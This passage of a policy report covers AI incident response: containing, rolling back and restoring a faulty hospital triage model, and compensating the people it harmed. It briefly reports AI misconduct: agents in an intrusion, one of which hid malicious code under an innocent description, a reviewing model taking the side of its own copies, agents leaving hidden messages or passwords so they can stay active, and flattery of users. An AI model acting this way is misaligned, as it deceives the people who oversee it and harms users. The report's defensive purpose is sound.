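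C would face a milder version of this choice. If its hospitals refused to send failed triage cases to the developer, they would delay repairs to a model that was harming their own patients. If they sent everything without conditions, the developer could use the cases to build a more expensive product. A standard clause could let the developer use the cases to diagnose the fault and test the repair, but require separate consent for any other training. In return, C, D and E would receive the repaired version for free and a copy of the findings.

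Governments should settle the terms of access to the model and its records before an incident, as the unfinished annex shows. During an incident, a ministry facing 40 extra errors a day has a strong reason to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

### Models for the responders themselves

Investigators also need access to capable models that were not involved in the incident. Safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's log analysis because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would normally take days. The stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

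Filters designed to prevent hacking also interfered at first with the outside investigators' analysis at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues call the version of the model without those filters crucial to their work. OpenAI could provide that version because it had invited the investigators and knew who they were. A health ministry's specialist calling from C on a Saturday night would have to prove their identity and purpose.

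Developers could reduce this problem by approving responders in advance. Each member of an international roster might have an account that works with reduced safeguards once an incident begins. The developer would log all use of the account so that it can investigate misuse. Criminals would want these accounts, so they should stay switched off until two people, one at the developer and one at the coordinating body, agree to activate them. The team would still need its own open model, because the developer might refuse access or its service might be down.

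Governments have not had equal access to the strongest defensive tools. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It wanted them to secure their software before others had similar tools. The partners it named were mostly large American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month, and Anthropic said it was in discussions with American officials. It is unclear which governments, if any, could have used the model in an emergency such as a hospital network failure, rather than only test it.

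An open-weight model avoids dependence on such decisions, but it may not be trustworthy, especially if it comes from a rival country. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wants the EU's cybersecurity agency and national response teams to say which models, including non-European ones, are good enough for defensive work and how to run them offline. Running a model offline would prevent it from sending patients' records abroad, but it could still misread the logs.

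The choice of model can also bias the findings. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts, some of which showed other copies of the same model taking part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description. An investigation with less data could run an unrelated model over the same transcripts and have people read the cases where the two models disagree.

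## Withdrawing a model, rolling it back and restoring service

Responders can contain a faulty model before they investigate what went wrong. Microsoft lists acting first to contain the harm as one of the incident response practices that still work for AI, where a system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first one. Withdrawing the model is only one form of containment, and often not the best, because people may still depend on the service. Without the triage model, the hospitals in countries C, D and E would still have to sort 2,000 patients every day.

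### Six ways to contain a model

The measures below are listed from mildest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for a hosted model whose operators are on duty and willing to act.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | How quickly | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs or outputs, or change the system prompt | Developer, or a deployer for its own product | Hours | The fault is still in the model, and a filter catches only what its designers expected |
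| Remove a tool or permission | Whoever controls the account or software that grants it, often the deployer | Minutes | The model can still give bad advice |
| Restrict users, uses or countries | Developer or host, or a deployer for its own staff | Hours | People outside the restriction are still at risk |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Developer or host, or a deployer that runs its own copy | About a day for a large service | The earlier version may share the fault |
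| Suspend the model | Developer or host, or each deployer for itself | Minutes | Users lose the service |
| Quarantine the weights, so that nobody can run them | Everyone who holds a copy | Hours to days | Unknown copies keep running |

Hospitals could add a filter themselves. If the update mostly underrates chest pain, the program that connects the model to the hospital's records could send every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse. A programmer might add this in an afternoon, but it wouldn't protect patients whose symptoms nobody had yet linked to the fault.

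Removing a permission works best when the system acts by itself. If the triage software puts patients in the queue automatically, the hospital could require a nurse to confirm each placement, although a nurse in a hurry may confirm everything. If an agent is breaking into other people's computers, cutting off its internet access could end the harm completely.

Withdrawing a model or rolling it back is much easier if someone limited the system's powers beforehand. *SoK* describes "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, reaches its tools through a controlled connection and needs human approval for some steps, and the operator can restore an earlier version. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission frameworks for agents third in importance among their priorities for AI security.

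Restricting a model by country can leave some victims exposed, as xAI's limits on Grok did. Quarantine suits a model that is dangerous wherever it runs, such as OpenAI's hacking prototype, but would be excessive for the triage update, which is harmless on a computer that no hospital uses.

Responders can also combine measures, starting with one that takes an hour and replacing it with a better one the next day.

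### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful statements.

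Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the faulty update's worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, overnight, and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. The faulty version was in full use for about three days before the rollback began.

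OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o before it had fully diagnosed the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May, after the old version was back. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

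The more useful part of that account explains why testing missed the fault. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the other results were good. OpenAI says this was "the wrong call" and promises to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when nobody can measure them precisely.

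A developer could easily make the same mistake with a repair. If the triage developer checked its repaired model with the tests that the faulty update had passed, it could miss the fault again. User satisfaction would not be much of a safeguard either, because nurses might well like a model that shortened the queue by underrating some patients.

OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce the change in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. If a hospital does not know that its model has changed, it has little reason to suspect the model when more patients come to harm.

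### A rollback step by step

The developer first has to choose which version to restore. An acceptable record over months of use in the same hospitals is a better reason to choose a version than its being the most recent one before the update. NIST, NSA and CISA include clean recovery baselines, meaning trusted copies an organisation can return to, among the ordinary preparations for an incident. For an AI system, the baseline has to include the exact weights and every setting.

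Next, somebody should check that the chosen version lacks the fault. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains that replaying a single failure cannot confirm an AI repair, so the team needs the full replay test. Four nurses would need about ten hours to score the cases, and the faulty update would cause about 17 more harmful errors if the hospitals kept using it during that time. When hospital records already show months of good results with the old version, it makes more sense to restore that version at once and run the test afterwards.

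The developer and the hospitals then need to restore the prompts, tools and data that the old version used. Perhaps nobody has tested the old model with a new system prompt. The data can be a bigger problem. *SoK* gives the example of an AI assistant for an electricity grid that draws on manuals and supplier notices. If an attacker corrupts one of these documents, the assistant may recommend an unsafe switching operation, and other tools may copy the mistake. Restoring last month's model would not help, because it would read the same corrupted document.

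The fourth step is to release the restored version in stages. The developer might start with one hospital in each country, which together make about 200 decisions a day, and have nurses check every recommendation before anyone acts on it. In two days, the nurses would check about 400 recommendations and should expect to find about 4 dangerous ones if the rate is back to 1%, or about 12 if it is still 3%. If the developer and hospitals agreed beforehand to stop at eight or more, they would have about a 91% chance of stopping a version that still had the fault and about a 5% chance of stopping a good one.

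If the other 27 hospitals keep using the faulty update during those two days, it would cause another 72 harmful errors. For a version with a long and good record in the same hospitals, the stages could last hours, mainly to catch technical problems, much as OpenAI took a day over its rollback. A newly repaired model has no such record and should go through the full check.

Finally, the hospitals have to keep monitoring. If nurses across the three countries checked a random 100 recommendations a day, they would reach 400 every four days and could apply the same rule. They would get a false alarm about once every 80 days. If the fault came back, it could cause up to 160 additional harmful errors in the first four days. Checking only 50 a day would save two and a half hours of nurses' time daily, but the first result would take eight days, and the fault could cause up to 320 additional harmful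 errors in that time.

### Why withdrawal does not undo harm

Even a very fast withdrawal may come too late for those who have already received the faulty version. In the clearest example, which involved ordinary software, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file on Friday 19 July 2024 that crashed Windows computers. The file made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value when it had only 20. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, and the file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million devices in that time.

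Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet downloaded it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could fetch the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors (copies of the program, one per computer) online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. However, the percentage includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so it makes the repair of the damaged computers look faster than it was.

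CrowdStrike had sent the file to all of these customers at once. It has since begun releasing such files in stages, which would have exposed far fewer computers in the same 78 minutes.

Rolling back the triage model would leave the hospitals with working computers, but also with patients whom the model had already sorted wrongly. Some would still be in the waiting room, and others would have gone home. If the update had run for 15 days, it would have made 30,000 recommendations. At three minutes each, nurses would need 1,500 hours to check them all, or about 47 eight-hour shifts for each of four nurses.

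The host could shorten the list by running all 30,000 cases through the restored version, so that nurses look only at those where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagreed on 5% of cases, four nurses could check the resulting 1,500 in about 19 hours each. They should begin with patients who are still waiting or who went home in the past two days, because treatment may still help them. This method would miss patients whom both versions sorted wrongly, so the hospitals should also recheck anyone who comes back or complains.

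Other records may need correcting. If the hospital stored the model's urgency ratings in patients' files, a doctor or another program might rely on a wrong rating months later. The hospital should mark every rating from the faulty version as unreliable, even if it cannot check them all.

### When switching off does more harm

Ministries also have to weigh the harm from a faulty model against the harm from losing it. Let *f* be the number of harmful errors a day with the faulty model, and *m* the number a day when staff work without it. *T* is the number of days until a safe version is available, and *S* is the one-off harm from changing over, for instance because staff are out of practice. Switching off does less harm than carrying on if

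(*f* − *m*) × *T* > *S*

The two sides are equal at the break-even point. For the triage update, *f* is 60 because all the model's errors stop when the hospitals switch it off. The figure of 40 extra errors applies only when comparing the update with the old version.

Suppose that the AI system causes 60 harmful errors a day, that staff sorting every patient by hand would make 50 a day, and that the changeover would cause another 30 in total. Switching the system off then causes fewer errors only if the developer needs more than three days to restore the old version. If the developer can restore it in one day, leaving the system on leads to 60 errors and switching it off leads to 80, so the hospitals should wait. If the developer needs ten days, leaving it on leads to 600 errors and switching it off leads to 530, so they should switch it off.

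The hospitals might also switch off the model for only some patients. Suppose 30 of the 40 extra errors each day affect the 400 patients over 70. If nurses sorted those patients by hand and left the rest to the model, the total would fall to 36 errors a day. The table shows the total errors under each choice over 25 days, adding 30 for any switch to sorting by hand.

| What the hospitals do | Harmful errors a day | Total over 25 days |
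|---|---|---|
| Keep using the faulty update | 60 | 1,500 |
| Sort everyone by hand | 50 | 1,280 |
| Sort everyone by hand with too few nurses | 80 | 2,030 |
| Sort only patients over 70 by hand | 36 | 930 |
| Return to the earlier version | 20 | 500 |

Delaying the rollback by 25 days leads to 1,000 more harmful errors than rolling back immediately. Switching the model off would avoid only 220 of them, and would make matters worse if there were too few nurses. For a test agent that nobody depends on, *m* and *S* are close to zero, so the operator should stop it at the first sign of harm.

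Often nobody knows *T*, because the developer says only that a fix will come "soon". The choice then resembles the ski-rental problem in computer science, in which a skier who does not know how long the season will last must decide whether to keep renting skis or buy a pair. The hospitals could carry on for the break-even time of three days, then switch off if the old version is still not back. This would cause at most 60 more errors than sorting by hand with no changeover harm, twice the 30 from switching off on the first day. The ministry can tell the developer about the deadline, which may speed up the fix.

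The weakest number in the calculation is *m*, because no study appears to have measured the harm to patients when a hospital loses an AI system. The nearest evidence comes from ransomware attacks that disable a hospital's computers. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that such attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 older patients on public insurance from 2016 to 2021. Those hospitals lost access to medical records, test results and much else, so losing one triage model should do less damage. A hospital could estimate *m* better by having staff sort some patients without the model once a month and having someone check the results. The practice would also reduce *S*.

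The formula also treats all errors as equal, although one patient may wait an extra hour and another may die. If the model's errors tend to be more serious than the nurses', the ministry should give them more weight.

### Copies, altered versions and shared faults

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall every copy, but it can publish a warning, a corrected version and the hash of the faulty weights, so that hospitals can check whether they have the faulty version. Websites such as Hugging Face can remove that version. A hospital that kept the previous version can roll back without asking anyone. For a small country with good technical staff, rolling back could be quicker than persuading a foreign company to act.

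**Altered versions.** A hash identifies only exact copies. If D's hospitals had trained the model further on their own patients' data, or compressed it to run on cheaper computers, the hash would be different but the fault would probably remain. The developer's rollback would not change D's version. D would have to repeat its training on the earlier model and test the result, which could take weeks. Governments could ask deployers to record which model theirs came from, so that a warning about the original reached everyone who had altered it. *SoK* notes that shared AI components can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure.

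**Retired models.** The earlier version may no longer be in service anywhere. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days, after many people complained. It could do so because it still had the weights and the equipment to run them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That is a good policy, but a host may still need time to find computers and compatible software. A retired version may also have security weaknesses that its successor fixed, so the hospitals might have to limit its connections to other systems.

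Rolling back an update doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. For example, a hospital triage model might make errors because neither version can read a new admission form properly. The developer could go back to a still older version, but the hospitals would do better to bring back the old form. If no available version is safe for some group of patients, nurses have to triage those patients themselves until one is.

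### Advice from abroad and decisions at home

A foreign adviser can estimate the numbers in the formula, recommend a measure and explain which problems it would leave unsolved. The adviser should not make the decision, because they do not know how many nurses are on duty and are not accountable to the patients. Each hospital decides whether its staff use the model, unless the ministry has the legal power to decide for all hospitals. The developer or the host decides what happens to the model itself, although the home state may be able to order its withdrawal.

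The most useful advice would be short. It would name one measure and the next-best alternative, estimate the harm from each, and give the hour by which someone must choose. An adviser who says only that the model is unsafe leaves the minister to guess whether sorting by hand would be safer. Advisers should also say what they are unsure about.

Officials can make some of these decisions in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out how to respond to defined situations, with technical systems to enforce it automatically. Johnson describes the American advice as calling for "shut down policies" that govern when a company should take a model or test offline. A health ministry could similarly require a hospital to go back to the earlier version if nurses find eight dangerous recommendations among 400, and the adviser would then only have to check the count.

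Governments may still disagree about whether to switch the model off, and each can be right for its own country. Suppose the 50 harmful errors a day from sorting by hand would be 10 in C, 25 in D and 15 in E, while the faulty model causes 20 in each. C and E should switch the model off, and D, which has fewer nurses, should keep using it until the old version is back. The total would then be 45 errors a day. Shutting the model down in all three countries would raise the total to 50, with all the additional harm in D.

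Since C's hospitals can stop using the model, the developer should leave it available to countries that have good reason to keep it, provided their hospitals know about the fault and can protect the patients most at risk. This reasoning fails when the system harms people who do not use it. Hugging Face, for example, could not protect itself by declining to use OpenAI's agents. Then the developer should stop the system everywhere, and if it refuses, its home state should force it to.

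### Returning to service

The October 2026 American practices are a starting point for deciding when to return a model to service, but they need some adapting for a triage model. The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. Others cover narrow permissions and ways to block or end an agent's activity quickly.

| Condition for return | What it could mean for the triage model |
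|---|---|
| The restored version does not have the fault | It has passed the replay test and the two-day check, under limits that the ministry set beforehand |
| Containment has worked | The host has confirmed which version every customer is running, and hospitals with their own copies have checked theirs |
| Permissions are no wider than necessary | The model recommends, and a nurse places the patient in the queue |
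| Staff can stop it quickly | Every hospital has practised switching to sorting by hand |
| People take part in the monitoring | Nurses check a random sample and send the count to the ministry |
| Somebody senior accepts the remaining risk | The hospital's director signs after reading the investigators' findings |

For an agent, the second condition is harder to meet. Johnson notes that, under the guidance, testers should search their systems for anything agents could use to stay active or communicate secretly. An agent that has left behind a hidden message or a working password could cause the same trouble as soon as it returns to service.

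The American guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies were doing almost exactly this when testing their most advanced models, because the models produce too much data for people to read. A triage service is easier to supervise because a nurse can judge one recommendation in about three minutes.

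The last condition may be the easiest to treat as a formality. According to Johnson, the agencies want company executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project and to decide only after hearing about the relevant risks. OpenAI's leaders lacked some information about the risks when the company resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

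## Support for the people and organisations harmed

After a rollback, the hospitals in countries C, D and E still have to find and help the patients whom the faulty triage model sorted wrongly. If they used the update for 25 days, the model made 50,000 decisions, about 1,500 of which were harmful errors. At first, nobody knows which patients these errors affected. The earlier version would also have made about 500 of the errors, but those patients need treatment as much as the other 1,000 do.

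### The steps, and which ones need data from abroad

Support would follow roughly this order, though treatment should begin before the list of patients is complete.

| Step | What it means for the triage patients | What has to come from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Identify those affected | List everyone whom the faulty version sorted | The host's record of which version each hospital was using, and when |
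| Tell them | Phone those at most risk and write to the rest | Usually nothing, except for patients who have since left the country |
| Meet urgent needs | Examine and treat them, and cover travel or lost wages | Nothing, unless C lacks the treatment |
| Correct records and decisions | Mark wrong ratings and undo anything based on them | Confirmation that the developer and host have corrected their copies |
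| Restore accounts or services | Give back a missed appointment or a place on a waiting list | The cooperation of any foreign company that runs the service |
| Compensate | Pay for injuries, lost income and funerals | Evidence about the update, and probably the money |

C's ministry can do much of this with its own staff and records. It needs foreign help mainly to draw up the list and to pay compensation. The hospitals could draw up the list themselves if their software saved the version number with each recommendation.

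Hospitals, rather than the developer, should inform patients, because they have the patients' addresses and can answer medical questions. The developer therefore needs to tell hospitals early. NIST, NSA and CISA place coordination with affected parties in the last of their five stages, after recovery. An organisation that followed the stages in order would warn hospitals much too late.

Telling people too soon can also cause harm. In May 2018, England's health secretary announced that up to 450,000 women had missed an invitation to their final breast screening because of a computer fault. A month later, the estimate had fallen to 174,000. The triage hospitals could phone the patients at most risk immediately and send everyone else a letter that explains what is still uncertain, lists symptoms to watch for and gives a number to call.

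In other incidents, restoring a service may be the most urgent step. If a bank's model wrongly froze customers' accounts, someone who could not pay the rent would need access that day, and compensation a year later would be a poor substitute.

### Reviewing 50,000 decisions

All 50,000 decisions need some review because a harmful error looks like any other recommendation. A patient whom the model wrongly sent to the back of the queue may have gone home without knowing anything was wrong, so the hospitals cannot rely on complaints to find these errors.

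Checking them all at three minutes each would take nurses 2,500 hours, but they can find many of the errors much sooner if they start with the patients most likely to be affected. Suppose again that three quarters of the added errors affected patients over 70, who make up a fifth of the total.

| Patients | Decisions | Harmful errors | Error rate | Nurses' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 10,000 | 850 | 8.5% | 500 hours |
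| 70 and under | 40,000 | 650 | 1.6% | 2,000 hours |

The nurses would find 57% of the errors in a fifth of the time if they started with the older patients, but would miss 650 people by stopping there.

Within each group, the order of calls should depend on how likely an error is, how serious it would be and whether treatment can still help. An error is more likely where the restored version of the system disagrees with the faulty one, especially if the faulty version rated the case as less urgent. A patient with a possible untreated infection may deserve a call before one whose case was more probably misjudged but whose broken wrist a doctor has since set.

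Even with a ranked list, the nurses have to decide when to stop checking. Suppose 30,000 decisions remain at the bottom of the list, and the nurses check a random 400 and find no errors. They can be about 95% confident that the error rate in that group is below 0.75%, but this could still mean more than 200 harmed patients. The hospitals might then write to every patient in the group and examine those who report symptoms.

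The hospitals also need support. A foreign government could lend nurses or pay for temporary staff, so that the review does not take people away from new patients. This help should be given even if a hospital may be partly at fault, perhaps because of its settings. The hospital's share of the bill can be settled later.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands and Australia have had to find and compensate large numbers of people after automated systems contributed to wrong decisions. Both cases were domestic, so in each a single government made the decisions, held the records and paid the costs. Neither was purely an AI failure. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula. The Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to choose some of the benefit claims that staff checked for fraud, but harsh rules and officials' decisions caused much of the harm.

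From 2004 to 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over minor mistakes. Families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

When the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the progress report in Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400.

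The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, out of €11.6 billion set aside, according to the finance ministry's answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent was the main compensation for parents, and much of the rest went on other forms of help. By February 2024, for example, the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million in debts and arrears, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024).

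The Dutch experience shows the risk of relying on a quick check. Each application went through a quick check and then, unless the parent declined it, a full review in which a personal caseworker asked for the parent's own account. The quick check missed 14,805 parents whom the full review later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. A triage review that looked only at disagreements between two versions of the model could similarly miss people who were harmed.

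The government may also have paid many people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 such people. NRC's sources said officials had believed parents who said they never got a warning letter, although records showed that the tax office had sent one. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejects the finding in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), because the records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. She also refuses to reopen the cases because this would put families through uncertainty again.

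Nobody can settle that dispute without repeating the reviews. But even if NRC is right, the minimum payments to those 20,000 parents come to €600 million, about 5% of the money set aside. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports Palmen's estimate that finishing a year late would cost about €200 million, so checking everyone more strictly could easily have used up much of the saving.

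Proving individual losses has been the slowest part. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that could assess some 900 cases a year. The government now directs them to two faster routes, which pay standard amounts and mostly presume that the tax office's demands caused the losses. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation, but they must then show that the demands plausibly caused their losses, and many will probably receive less.

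Victims seem to want more than speed. Of the two faster routes, four in five parents choose a foundation that listens to their stories over an online service that can make an offer within a month, even though the foundation takes about three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The foundation completes about 300 cases a month, but would need to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of finishing financial compensation by the end of 2027. Municipal help with matters such as housing and health is due to run until at least 2030, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

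### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who had worked only half the year could appear to have hidden income while on benefits, and the government would demand money they did not owe. The scheme affected about 450,000 people, some of whom went without food or took their own lives, and has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

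The Australian government first settled a class action over its robodebt scheme in 2021 and paid out about A$112 million the next year. A public inquiry then revealed that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations, and the victims' lawyers appealed. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments will not start until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

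The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave victims until 6 March 2026 to register or lose their entitlement to payment, although the court later allowed late registrations until May. Services Australia already had enough information to send the notices by post, email or text. It could perhaps have offered everyone eligible a basic payment without an application and required registration only from those who wanted more. The triage hospitals also know who their patients are, so patients should not have to apply to have their cases reviewed.

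Robodebt also shows the danger of reaching a final settlement before the facts are known. A triage patient should be able to accept an early payment without giving up the right to claim more, and that payment should count towards any later award.

### Victims of deepfakes and harmful conversations

People in sexualised deepfakes are harder to find than hospital patients. A company such as xAI may know which account uploaded a photograph to Grok, but not who is in it. Using facial recognition to find that person would further invade their privacy, so in most cases the victim has to come forward.

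Victims of AI-generated intimate images usually want the images taken down before anything else. StopNCII, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, calculates a hash of the image on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating platforms, which then look for copies. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, runs a similar service called Take It Down for images of people under 18. Neither service can do much about websites that do not take part. A generator can also turn one photograph into dozens of different images, and the victim may have to find and hash each one.

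Since 2018, a state-funded centre in South Korea has asked websites to delete sexual images of victims and searched for new copies, so that the victims do not have to keep looking themselves. It also refers them to counselling, medical care and legal help. In 2024, it assisted more than 10,000 people, including victims of deepfakes.

The care that people need after being harmed in conversations with chatbots depends on the harm. Someone with suicidal thoughts needs a crisis service, while someone with delusions may need a psychiatrist and help repairing relationships or finances. The Human Line Project, which began in Canada in 2025, offers peer support to people who have had such experiences and their families. There is still little evidence about which kinds of support work best.

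The chatbot transcript can help a clinician understand how a delusion developed. Most users can download their own conversations, but a bereaved family may have to ask the developer or a court, because some data protection laws, such as the EU's, do not cover the dead. If the chatbot stores memories between conversations, the user may want to save a copy and then delete them, because they could lead even a repaired model to reinforce the same delusion.

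The developer can search for worrying conversations but cannot reliably tell from the text who came to harm. An accusing or alarming message might make matters worse. It would be safer to tell everyone who used the faulty version what went wrong and direct them to services in their own country.

### Where help stops at a border

The Dutch government supports about 1,700 affected parents who live in 45 other countries, but Palmen's letter describes limits to this support. In the Netherlands, creditors had to stop collecting victims' debts for a year, but the government cannot impose this on foreign creditors. Belgium, where half of these 1,700 parents live, agreed to pause collection. Other countries may also count a parent's compensation as wealth, and the parent may then lose local benefits. Palmen considers it unrealistic to make tax and benefit agreements with all the countries concerned.

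These parents at least have a claim against a government that accepts responsibility for them, whereas a patient in D has no such relationship with the government of A. D's welfare office can help the patient with rent but cannot make a developer in A pay compensation, and A's legal aid may not be available to someone who lives in D.

Services for deepfake victims have similar limits. Australia's online safety regulator can order a site to remove an intimate image within 24 hours, and American law now requires platforms to do so within 48 hours of a valid request. But the operator of a website in a third country may ignore both. Crisis line staff generally know only the hospitals and emergency services in their own country.

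Suing across a border is slow and uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether existing liability law can handle harm from general-purpose AI, partly because it is hard to trace an injury to a design choice. The EU's revised product liability rules will help some victims because they explicitly cover software and, when the manufacturer is outside the EU, allow a claim against its importer or representative in the EU. However, they apply only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they would not help D if it is not an EU member.

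A better arrangement would let D's patients apply at home, in their own language, to an office that passes the claims to A or to an international fund. The Dutch support team abroad is a partial model. It tries to connect parents to local services, and it can pay reasonable costs where those services are missing or inadequate.

### Ways to pay before anyone settles fault

People harmed by AI rarely receive money. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found compensation in 65 incidents, about 6% of those it studied, and AI companies paid in 53 of those 65. The true share may be higher because some companies settle privately.

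Other industries have compensation schemes that pay without proof of negligence, though claimants must still show some connection between the accident or product and the harm.

| Scheme | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents: revised Paris and Brussels conventions | The plant's operator through its insurance, then the government of the plant's country, then all member governments | Damage from a nuclear accident | About €1.5 billion per accident across the three layers |
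| Oil spills: 1992 Fund and Supplementary Fund | The tanker owner's insurer, then companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea | Tanker pollution in a member country, when the owner's insurance does not cover all of it | About $280 million per spill, or $1 billion in countries that joined the Supplementary Fund |
| Covid-19 vaccines: the COVAX scheme for 92 poorer countries and territories | Donors, through a small charge on each dose | Death or permanent impairment linked to a vaccine that COVAX supplied | 12 times the country's GDP per person, multiplied by a factor for severity |
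| AI proposals | Undecided: developers, their insurers, governments or a mixture | Harm from an AI system | No agreed figure |

The compensation model for oil tanker spills would suit hosted AI best. The parties that profit from the oil trade pay for its accidents, and victims do not need to live in the tanker's home country to receive compensation. An AI fund could similarly collect money from large developers and hosts in proportion to their revenue. It could not easily collect from the developer of a free open-weight model, so the other companies would have to cover that harm or governments would have to contribute.

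The vaccine formula is quick to apply, but it pays $24,000 for a death in a country with a GDP of $2,000 per person and $120,000 for a death in a country five times richer. If C were the richer country and D the poorer, a patient's family in C would receive five times as much as one in D for a death caused by the same model error. An AI fund could set a common minimum payment and add compensation for lost earnings.

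*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes no-fault compensation for AI harm, modelled on schemes for workplace injuries. It argues that victims would be paid quickly and that developers and users would report problems more readily if they did not fear litigation. For international compensation, Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, suggests considering the layered system used for nuclear accidents, in which private insurance pays first, then a pooled fund, then governments. Insurers already sell some AI cover, but Tran warns that relying on private insurance would leave victims worse off in countries where the insurance market is weak.

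### Whether a fund would shield developers

Critics can fairly object that a fund lets a careless developer pass its costs to others. Tran worries that public backing would make everyone share the losses while the companies kept the profits, and might encourage countries to weaken their rules. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly warns that unless liability depends on how well a company controlled its system, insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else will pay.

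The usual reply is that the fund can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever caused the harm. To illustrate the sums involved with invented figures, suppose an AI fund pays an average of $20,000 for each of the 1,500 triage errors, or $30 million in all. The 1,000 errors that the update added account for $20 million of the total.

| Arrangement | What the triage developer can expect to pay |
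|---|---|
| Ten developers share the $30 million equally, with no recovery | $3 million |
| No fund, and one in ten victims of the added errors sues and wins $20,000 | $2 million |
| The fund has a 60% chance of recovering the $20 million | $12 million |

A compensation fund that does not recover its payments from the developer would shield the developer from most of the cost. Ordinary litigation would do the same if few victims could afford to sue, and it would leave most of them with nothing. A fund that does recover its payments could put more pressure on the developer than victims could on their own, because it can hire lawyers and technical experts for all of them at once.

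The fund would need its own legal right to recover money from the developer. If it could only take over each patient's claim, it would face the same problem of proof as the patients. The update added 750 of the 850 errors affecting older patients, so without other evidence, the update is 88% likely to have caused each one. For younger patients, it added 250 of the 650 errors, or 38%. A court that asks whether the update more likely than not caused each error might make the developer pay for all the older patients' errors and none of the younger patients' errors. Letting the fund charge for the 1,000 errors the update added would be fairer to both sides, and nobody would have to decide which patients' errors to count.

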